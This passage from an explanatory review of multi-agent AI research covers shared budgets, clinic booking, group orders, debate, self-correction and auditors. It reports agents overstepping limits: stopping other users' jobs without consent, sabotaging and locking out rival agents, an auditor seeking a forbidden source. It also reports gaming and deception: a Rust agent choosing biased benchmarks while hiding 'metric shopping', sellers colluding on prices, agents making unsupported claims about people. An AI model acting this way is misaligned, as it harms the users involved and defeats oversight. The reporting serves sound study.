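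Anthropic's agents were building a game, while Dochkina's wrote plans and reviews for invented business problems, such as moving a company to a new security system. Overlapping paragraphs from two agents make a plan longer, and a model judge may even like it better, but incompatible changes to a game may stop it from working. Anthropic also measured how the agents worked together over 12 hours, whereas Dochkina measured the quality of one answer to which each agent contributed in turn.

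The two results are compatible, because in both experiments telling agents which roles to take had little effect by itself. Dochkina found large differences when changing what agents could see before they started work. Anthropic kept this constant, giving its swarms the same forum and shared code under all three prompts. It's still unknown whether a fixed order would help a swarm build a game, but it would be slow with 80 agents, because each would have to wait for all those before it.

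Pitre and colleagues' debates support this reading. The researchers gave the same questions to teams that differed in only one respect. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made agents switch back and forth between answers less often, but it didn't reduce the number of wrong results. Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't reduce it either. But letting agents look up documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts.

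Roles and hierarchy can still help when they fix a known fault. Cemri and colleagues noticed ChatDev agents ending discussions they had no authority to end. They rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could close a discussion, and the success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In a separate change, they turned the pipeline into a loop that stopped only when the chief technology agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or when it reached a round limit. This raised the rate to 40.6%, so ChatDev still failed most of the tasks.

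## What happens when agents serve different people or conflicting goals?

Agents with a shared goal often fail because instructions get lost and checking is weak. When each agent works for a different person, the group can do badly even if every agent serves its own principal well. This usually happens because the agents are competing for a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments.

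### Two agents and one budget

Suppose the town council's housing office and its library each have an agent, and the two agents share an overnight computing budget of 100 units. Each agent has one job, which needs 80 units and is useless unless it finishes. The housing job is worth 10 points to the housing office, and the library job is worth 4 to the library. If both jobs run at once, each uses 50 units and neither finishes.

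| | Library agent runs its job | Library agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Housing agent runs its job | housing 0, library 0 | housing 10, library 0 |
| Housing agent holds back | housing 0, library 4 | housing 0, library 0 |

For an agent that serves only its own office, running the job is never worse than holding back, and is better when the other agent holds back. So both agents run their jobs and the council gets nothing. A single agent serving both offices would run the housing job and leave the library's for another night, for a total of 10.

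If the housing agent will run its job anyway, the library's agent neither gains nor loses by holding back. It has a reason to hold back only if it gives some weight to the housing office's interests or the two agents make a deal, such as letting the library go first tomorrow.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 77 scenarios, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, it compared a coordinator, one agent serving every user, with a group of agents that each served one user and could message each other. It used requests that a single agent could easily handle, so that any difference would come from coordination.

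The scenarios are set in four environments. Researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs. Programmers want their changes merged before a release, but the test machines can't check them all in time. Urgent patients phone a clinic that has no free appointments. Groups of people order food or book a trip together, and one person in the group has a special request. The table gives the results for two Claude models.

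| Environment | Measure of success | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent per user (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release | value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
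| Group orders and trips | special request honoured | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

The coordinator did better in every environment. Agents that could not message each other did far worse still with the token budget, at 7% and 2%, and rarely met the special request in a group order.

In a blog post on the same study, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) list products that already create such situations. For example, the delivery company DoorDash lets several people's agents add to one group cart. A coordinator may suit four colleagues ordering dinner, but it has to read everybody's requests. Rival companies would probably not agree to that, so the coordinator often shows what is possible but isn't a realistic alternative.

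### A night's budget for four researchers

In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs are evidence for a launch review on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has 40 routine checks and lets his agent drop as many as necessary. Rosa's work can wait until Friday.

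Stopping Omar's and Rosa's jobs at once would reduce the demand to 126 million tokens. Dropping five of Viktor's runs would reduce it to 99 million, and only Viktor would have much reason to object. But at the start, each agent knows only its own user's wishes. All the jobs start automatically, so an agent that does nothing leaves its user's jobs running. If every agent does nothing, the budget runs out with much of the work unfinished.

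Most agents in large groups did nothing. The share that acted at least once fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16 with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores also fell, which the researchers linked to inactivity, late starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that never finished. The larger groups had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline.

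Agents running on GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not compare its judgements with people's. Runs in which agents interfered this way usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. When no agent is responsible for setting priorities, one that overrules the others can free some of the budget, but the other agents' users might object to having their jobs stopped or shrunk without being asked.

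Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own was a better remedy. It helped at every group size, whether the lead had sole control over changes to the jobs or could only give advice. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, groups of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. That comparison somewhat favours the leads, because they were told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone."

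### A leader needs priorities

The software release shows that a lead alone may not be enough. In the hardest of its three scenarios, groups without a lead achieved 65% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a lead without further guidance lowered these figures to 38% and 44%.

The agents already had a general instruction to merge the most valuable set of changes. But in pairs of merged changes, the groups merged the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a random order. The coordinator did so 97% to 100% of the time.

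The groups improved when the researchers gave the release manager's order of priority to the lead and all the agents, and had the lead start by ruling out the last change on the list. Both models then averaged 97% across the three scenarios, better than the coordinator. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead, as did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last change. These results come from only about five runs per scenario, and some similar combinations of instructions did much worse. Still, they suggest that the agents mainly lacked a definite ranking, which either a leader or a list can supply.

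### Seventeen callers and a full calendar

To get an urgent patient seen at the clinic, an agent had to reschedule someone else's routine appointment. Each caller had a separate agent, so each group had 17 to 52 agents. In half the scenarios, the patient gave all the important facts in one call. In the other half, the facts were spread over two to five calls, and different agents could receive them.

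Scattering the facts strongly affected some models. GPT-5.6 Sol groups succeeded with 92.8% of patients when the facts came together, close to the coordinator's 96.8%. When the facts were scattered, the groups succeeded with 56.9% and the coordinator with 92.6%. The scattered condition resembles a hidden profile because several agents each hold part of the case for acting.

But Opus 5 agents often had the facts and still didn't act on them. In 80% of the scattered cases they missed, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end of the run. Opus 5 agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered something other than an appointment, such as a place on the waiting list or advice to go to the emergency department.

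Overall, Opus 5 agents in the clinic scenarios succeeded 81.0% of the time when they couldn't message each other and 69.5% when they could. With or without messaging, they had the same calendar and patient notes, which apparently held most of what they needed.

The researchers then gave every agent in the group three instructions: don't send an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day visit, act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both final rates are well above the coordinator's, but the coordinator did not get these instructions and might have improved with them.

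### Ordering before reading the messages

In the group orders, one user might want only a side dish or offer to pay more than an even share of a holiday rental. Some requests concern safety, such as asking to eat early because of a medication schedule. Any agent can edit the shared order, but one agent has to place it.

The agents nearly always passed the request on. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, the agent that placed the order was the user's own or had been sent the request. But that agent had the request in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. The harness delivered each message as a new turn, so an agent could finish ordering before seeing a message that was already waiting. Agents honoured the request in 56% to 68% of orders when they had seen it and in 19% to 36% when they had not.

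To test remedies, Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs that had failed. Repeating them without changes fixed 45.5% of the failures with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. These rates rose to 73.1% and 62.3% when the ordering software refused to place an order until the agent had read its messages. Letting only a lead place the order did no better than repeating the run unchanged, even though leads had helped with the token budget. One plausible reason is that a lead with unread messages is as badly informed as any other agent.

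Agents also changed the order against the special request, such as by removing the item a user had asked for. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, and 519 times in one run with Sonnet 5. Written house rules required agents to hear from another person's agent before changing that person's items. The rules raised the share of requests honoured from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, but over 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items still broke the rule. Agents can't ignore a check built into the ordering software the way they can ignore a rule in their prompt.

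The agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. A made-up example is an agent telling the others that a user is happy to share a dish when nothing it has read suggests this. House rules hardly changed how often agents made such claims. Another Claude model identified the claims, again without a comparison with human judgements. The study doesn't show that they caused orders to fail, but they are still a problem because an agent that hears one may be unable to check it with the person concerned.

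### A market that worked better

Agents acting for different people can also do well. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a market in which employees each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. The agents traded well but knew too little about the people they represented, which was the main reason the market fell short. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as the person it represented 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

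A swap is an easier setting than a shared budget because both sides must agree to it. An agent that bargains badly may end up with a dull book, but it can't use up everyone else's books.

### Three languages for one program

The researchers sharing a token budget could have reached a compromise, but Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions couldn't all be carried out. Three copies of the same model each had to convert the same program, which ran on a shared machine, into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model, and had seen similar behaviour in real use.

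With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, tried to shut each other out and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | one agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | all but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
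| Not settled | the conflict was still going on when time ran out |

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic attributes much of the older models' behaviour to not considering what the other agents were trying to do. The agents that reached a truce had recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile.

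Agents that end in a truce may still have behaved badly earlier. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force more quickly.

The truces also differed in who made the final decision. In many, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest over which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up what their users had asked for.

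At least two of the three users were bound to be disappointed. But the users had not agreed to a contest, and they might have decided for reasons other than speed, such as which language their staff could maintain. The 98% includes both kinds of truce, so it doesn't measure how often the agents left the decision to people.

### Sellers that don't compete

Agents can also cooperate too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. In its simplest form, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the wholesale price.

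Suppose three sellers pay 10 per item and charge 15, and 30 customers divide equally among them. Each seller earns 50 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 attracts all 30 customers and earns 120, but the others can cut theirs in the next round. If this continues until the price reaches 10, no seller earns anything. All three therefore earn more over many rounds if they keep the price at 15, which leaves customers paying 5 more per item than they would if the price fell to 10.

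When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Banning private messages is not enough to prevent this. Collusion would also be hard to detect by inspecting one agent, since matching a competitor's price is normal for a shop.

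Copies of one model don't always cooperate, though. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents could talk to each other, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

### A queue with 2.4 million requests

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

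A simple model shows why this is tempting. If the system accepts $C$ jobs and picks them at random from all the requests, an agent that sends $r_i$ requests can expect to get

$$C\,\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

jobs accepted, where the sum covers the requests of all the agents. If ten agents send 100 requests each, each gets a tenth of the places. An agent that doubles its requests raises its share to about 18%. Once all ten have doubled theirs, each is back to a tenth, and the system has twice as many requests to deal with.

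Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on rules might prevent such floods. It adds that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A limit on requests in the queue's own software would not depend on either.

### A town where wages stayed put

Human economies deal with competing wants partly through prices and wages, which tend to rise with demand. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, tested whether this happens among AI agents. They put 100 agents in a simulated town with 762 businesses, modelled on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents earned wages and bought goods, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages.

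The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many arrivals. With more tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high, because 50% more businesses made sales and each took in 3.07 times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Businesses took in about 1,048,000 rupees more and paid about 7,000 rupees more in wages. Owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale, however many tourists came.

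Agents hardly spent money given directly to them, either. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and nearly 13 simulated days later they still had 96.7% of the money. They spent 3% to 4% of the gift by the researchers' two estimates, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

The results of the pricing game and the town seem to conflict, since sellers in the game watched each other's prices closely and owners in the town ignored prices. But setting prices was the whole task in the game, while in the town it was one of 19 actions available, and agents used it about 18 times in a typical run of 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the town's design made prices sticky. Their agents also ran on small models, and replacing one model with another changed every outcome in that comparison, including inequality and median wealth. The town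 is therefore weak evidence about what stronger agents would do. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but they haven't tried this.

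## Do agents correct one another's mistakes?

Agents don't reliably correct one another's mistakes, such as lost conditions, premature agreement and badly handled bookings. Critics can fix wrong answers, but they can also spoil right ones. Researchers have counted both kinds of change in models that revise their own work, in debates and in teams with a dedicated critic. Whether review fixes more answers than it spoils depends heavily on how good the work was to begin with.

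### One round of review in numbers

Suppose a share $a$ of a team's answers is right. A reviewer goes through all of them, spoils a right answer with probability $b$ and repairs a wrong one with probability $c$. The new share of right answers is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,c$$

Take $a = 0.70$, $b = 0.05$ and $c = 0.10$. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer spoils 3.5 of the 70 right ones and repairs 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 0.695. The reviewer is twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it meets more than twice as many right answers. If the rates stay the same, further rounds take accuracy towards

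$$\frac{c}{b+c} = \frac{0.10}{0.15} \approx 0.667$$

wherever it started. A team that began at 20% would climb to the same level.

Review therefore helps only if

$$c > \frac{a}{1-a}\,b$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, repair has to be more than three times as likely as damage, and at 95%, more than 19 times as likely. The table shows the effect of the same reviewer ($b = 0.05$, $c = 0.10$) on three teams.

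| Right before review | Spoiled per 100 answers | Repaired per 100 answers | Right after review | Right after review if $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 52.5% | 55% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 3 | 69.5% | 73% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.5 | 90.75% | 95.5% |

In the last column, a reliable checker rejects every change for the worse, so accuracy can't fall. If the repair rate stayed constant, accuracy would eventually reach 100%.

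*MarkovScale* (2026) also models repeated revision as a chain with two states, right and wrong. But real repair rates fall over successive rounds because the easy mistakes get fixed first. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model had repaired about 20% of its mistakes after one round and gained little from later ones, while the older and weaker GPT-3.5 reached 68% by the third. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and only 22% of DeepSeek's. If this holds more widely, stronger agents make fewer mistakes but repair a smaller share of them.

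### What the early experiments found

In 2023, Du and colleagues asked several copies of a model to debate factual and reasoning questions over a few rounds. Accuracy improved, and debate became a popular design. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) notes that debate helped most when the first answers were wrong in different ways.

Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported that models rarely improve their own reasoning without outside feedback. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems, but only 183 after reviewing its own answers. Reitich calculates that it must have changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones, since it had only nine wrong answers to correct. When GPT-4 revised only the answers that the experimenters knew to be wrong, it corrected four of the nine, raising the total to 195.

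Kamoi and colleagues surveyed this research in 2024 and concluded, according to Metzger's *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), that self-correction works when reliable feedback comes from outside. They found no demonstrated success with feedback from another prompted model, except on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction. This matters for agent teams because most of their critics are models prompted to find faults.

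### Why debate often adds little to a vote

Agents in a debate usually vote at the end, so a good result may come from the vote rather than the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two by also counting the votes before the discussion began. It tested five copies of a small model on seven question sets. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, a plain vote 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

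Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. With Llama, voting stays about two points ahead even without arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, seven of them for the right answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, then hears five answers and adds a ball for each. If each answer it hears has a 70% chance of being right, it adds 3.5 balls for the right answer on average. The urn then holds 10.5 such balls out of 15, which is still 70%. In a single debate the share can rise or fall, and five wrong answers would lower it to 7 out of 15, or 47%. But the gains and losses cancel on average, a property that mathematicians call a martingale. As the model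 predicts, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round in the experiments.

Even with a flat average, debate can hurt the final vote, because agents that have read each other's answers err less independently.

The urn model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. An agent that could recognise a sound argument would move towards right answers more often than wrong ones, and average accuracy would rise. The theorem therefore applies to debate among agents that can't tell good reasons from bad, and the experiments suggest that these small models nearly fit that description.

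The researchers also tried an artificial rule that stopped an agent from changing its answer once it was right, which sets $b$ to zero. After five rounds, Qwen agents averaged 82.9% accuracy with this rule and about 71% without it. When each agent saw only some of its peers, accuracy under the rule rose only from 82.4% after two rounds to 83.6% after five, so most of the mistakes left after two rounds remained after five.

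An operator who doesn't know the answers can't apply such a rule. A practical substitute is to let agents keep any answer that matches the previous round's majority. This raised the five-round result to 75.2%, still slightly below a vote with no debate. *Statistical Scouting* reports that debate with other freely available models beat voting slightly on average, but many individual wins and losses cancelled out.

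### What newer models have changed

In more recent debates, agents can object often but rarely change position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions, using models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8. With friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% with hostile ones. Yet agents ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no right answer, so this doesn't measure correction, but it does show that frequent objections are poor evidence that an agent has changed its position.

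Asking a model to check itself still backfires often among freely available models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 of them on three tasks, and a second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Two of the results show the effect of the starting point well:

| Model and task | Right before | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
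|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their mistakes. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had many more right answers to begin with. Of five prompts compared on the reading questions, a neutral request to reconsider did the least harm, and more forceful instructions to switch answers led to more additional errors than additional corrections.

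Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, obtained better results with five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Taken together, the models scored higher on every benchmark after a second pass without outside help. The largest gains came on logic puzzles that require making every part of a long formula true. These puzzles are hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution line by line. The rates below are calculated from the counts of answers that changed.

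| Model and task | Right before | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzles | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |

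Only the gains on the logic puzzles are large enough to rule out chance. Haiku, in the last row, abandoned most of its right answers, but it had few to begin with and some were probably lucky guesses. Revision can also become automatic. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

On a broad reasoning benchmark, models gained more on question types that two judge models had rated easy to verify. Tasks with a formal answer fit this pattern. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models turned reasoning problems into logic programs, and the average success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.0% when they could revise the programs.

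The blanket claim from 2023 that models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. A capable model now often improves work that it can check, but gains little or nothing when checking is as hard as answering. Neither study tested any of the strongest models of late 2026, which start from higher accuracy and so have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that revision could spoil.

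### Good criticism that nobody uses

Another agent may notice mistakes that the first one missed, but a weaker agent may also introduce new ones. Reitich gave two small models the same 500 arithmetic problems, then let each answer again after reading the other's worked solutions. Alone, Llama 3.2 had solved 83.8% and Mistral 34.6%. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but made 114 right answers wrong, and its score fell to 67.4%. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 answers and made ten right answers wrong. Its score rose to 85.2%, but using Llama alone would have been nearly as accurate.

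Even an accurate critic is useful only if the agent it reviews acts on the criticism. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of team on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with every agent running on the same model. In a pipeline, one agent planned, another solved the problem and a third reviewed the solution. In an open discussion, three peers worked on a shared solution and all had to approve it before submission.

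| | Pipeline with reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repairs | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer and solved fewer problems. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline submitted the old one unchanged. (Precision measures how often a warning is right, so it doesn't count the errors a reviewer never mentions.)

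Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered the final success rate to 82.5%. Solvers acknowledged the criticism, but useful criticism changed the answer only 17.5% of the time. Putting the criticism directly into the text the solver was working from raised success to 86.3%, even though useful criticism changed the answer in only 22.7% of cases, less often than in the original pipeline. Uptake therefore can't fully explain how well a team does. In a smaller test with another model family, the gap in uptake reappeared, but the ranking of the arrangements changed.

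The stubbornness that wastes good criticism also protects right answers from bad criticism. Splitting the repair and damage rates into steps shows when each effect wins:

$$c = d\,u\,r \qquad\qquad b = f\,v$$

Here $d$ is the chance that the reviewer flags a wrong answer, $u$ that the author then changes it, and $r$ that the new answer is right. The reviewer flags a right answer with probability $f$, and the author then changes it with probability $v$. The study's figures give $u = 0.336$ and $v = 0.08$ for the pipeline, and $u = 0.935$ and $v = 0.29$ for the discussion. Suppose both use the same reviewer, with $d = 0.8$, $r = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$. If 70% of the answers start out right, the pipeline raises this to about 73% and the discussion to 79%. If 95% start out right, both lower accuracy, the pipeline to 94.9% and the discussion to 94.1%, because the author changes more right answers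 to wrong ones than the reverse.

### An auditor with little to find

Metzger tested an auditor agent in a task that required matching each segment of a classical text with its passage in an English translation. The test used 452 texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan, with 9,833 segments that human editors had already matched. One agent did the matching. The auditor, which ran on a different company's model, then read the source, the translation and the first agent's matches, and either approved the matches or asked for specific revisions.

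The auditor cleared 97% of the results at the first review. Its revisions turned 16 mismatched segments into matches and 13 matched segments into mismatches, a net gain of three in 9,833. The estimated cost tripled from about $2 to $6. In terms of the model, the audit repaired about 2.7% of the mismatches and spoiled about 0.14% of the matches. These effects nearly cancelled out because 93.9% of segments already matched before the audit.

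The low repair rate doesn't necessarily mean the auditor was careless. A panel of three other models judged 530 of the agent's 599 departures from the editors' version to be defensible alternatives. A majority of the panel judged only 68 to be errors, mostly minor, and 59 of these remained after the audit. The auditor's 97% approval rate was largely justified, but the rate alone doesn't show that, because an auditor that missed hundreds of serious mistakes could have had the same rate.

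The same auditor was very useful on longer texts. Metzger gave the agents ten complete Pāli discourses as their publisher presents them online, with notes and introductions mixed in. Working alone, the agent matched 84.3% of 1,486 segments. The audit raised this to 92.1%, gaining 116 segments and losing none. The mistakes were now large and easy to see. In one discourse, the English for 63 consecutive segments was off by one place, which a reader can notice by comparing a few lines.

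Mistakes could also be reduced without review. When Metzger cut the same discourses into short pieces, a single call to the model matched 93.4%, and the agent and auditor added almost nothing. He had used the editors' version to locate the pieces, so this result shows what good preparation could achieve, not what an operator would get immediately. The agents also avoided copying errors, a common kind of mistake, without a reviewer. In 445 of 452 sessions, they extracted the English text with code instead of retyping it, and the script that checked for copying errors never found one.

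Auditors can also need oversight. While reviewing one piece, an auditor tried to guess the web address of a line-by-line translation it had been instructed not to consult. The page didn't exist, so the auditor gained nothing.

### Which agent caused the failure?

Correcting an answer doesn't stop a faulty agent from repeating the mistake, so the team also has to find out which agent went wrong. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, whose agents voted privately on the cause of a failure, ran one of their tests in a simulated trading firm. They planted a fault in one of its 12 agents, such as making a news analyst invent a corporate scandal. The table shows how often each method identified the faulty agent.

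| Model | Single evaluator reading the full log | Private votes after self-review | Votes after reading each other's reviews | Votes after also questioning each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Sharing the reviews did so much damage because the firm's data feed had a conspicuous but harmless oddity. It reported financial results from the future, and most agents mentioned this in their reviews. When agents voted without seeing the other reviews, they usually named the problem they considered most serious, which was nearly always the planted fault. After reading the other reviews, many agents kept their own suspect and added the analyst who used the odd data. Among GPT-OSS 120B's votes, 82% still named the culprit but also named an innocent component.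 As a result, the innocent analyst received at least as many votes as the culprit.

This differs from an ordinary cascade, in which members abandon their own evidence. It also suggests letting each agent name only one suspect, a simple remedy that the researchers have not yet tested.

Planted faults make the task look easier than it is. On 121 failures that arose naturally in teams of two to four agents, private votes agreed with human experts about which agent was at fault in 48% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 31% to 41% for a single evaluator. The vote count also used the true number of faulty components, which nobody would know after a real failure. Every method did poorly on one planted fault, in which the agent assigned to argue for an investment undermined the case while appearing to make it. The full procedure, with questioning, caught it in three of 51 runs.

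### What correction needs

Mutual correction works when agents make enough mistakes to justify a review, when a reviewer can spot those mistakes more easily than the author could avoid them, and when the author acts on sound criticism but rejects mistaken criticism. These conditions matter less when an external checker can reject changes that make the work worse.

Learning that an answer is wrong helps an agent even when it works alone. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a lone agent solved 57.4% of the problems at its first attempt and 78.8% after an evaluator with the reference answers told it which attempts had failed. Open discussion between agents raised the first-attempt score to 78.6% without that feedback, which is good evidence that agents can help each other. But discussion used about 13 times as many tokens as the lone agent used for all its attempts, and the study didn't test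 whether a simple vote with the same number of tokens would have done as well.

A more thorough check can help even without a reference answer. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method repaired 38.7% of 393 wrong answers, compared with 17.3% when models critiqued and refined their own work.

Damage to programs can be easy to prevent. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and 28 of them stopped passing. When the model also received supporting material written by another model, 100 stopped passing. A harness that reran the tests after each revision and kept the old version whenever the new one failed would have prevented all of these losses, though the extra material would still have used some tokens.

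When there is no test to check answers, an operator can try revising only those that look doubtful. Zhang trained a program to select them using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On reading questions, revising every answer cut Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. With another model and task, the program allowed so few revisions that it prevented a gain of 28 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

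Operators can also test a reviewer before relying on it by giving the team a sample of jobs with known answers and comparing $c/b$ with $a/(1-a)$. The sample has to resemble the real work, because in Reitich's tests, rates measured on one mix of easy and hard problems could fail to predict the result on another. For a bus report, the council would have to test reviewers on figures and recommendations separately. A script can reject a revision that introduces an arithmetic error, but it can't stop a persuasive critic from convincing the drafter to drop a sound recommendation.

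## Do large populations of agents correct themselves?

A team's harness can assign a critic to every piece of work, but a large open population has no assigned critics, so a mistake gets corrected only if some agent happens to notice it and others heed the objection. Experiments have mostly found that agents in such populations either copy early choices or ignore each other, though some researchers had earlier hoped that good habits would spread without anyone designing them.

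### A hopeful experiment from 2024

In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) argued that agents left to socialise freely could develop norms that protect the group from bad members. They ran ten agents on Claude 2.1, which was one of the best models at the time, and gave them no roles or goals. For 30 rounds, the agents could invite each other to chat, accept or refuse invitations, and leave a conversation at any time. They increasingly returned to the same few partners.

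Some of these agents then played a public goods game in pairs. Each player gets $100 and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows by 30% before the two players split it equally. If both give everything, each ends up with $130. But a player gets back only 65 cents of every dollar it puts in, so if one player gives nothing and the other gives everything, the first ends up with $165 and the second with $65.

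The researchers sent in a malicious player that acted selfishly, and recorded what its partner contributed before and after meeting it.

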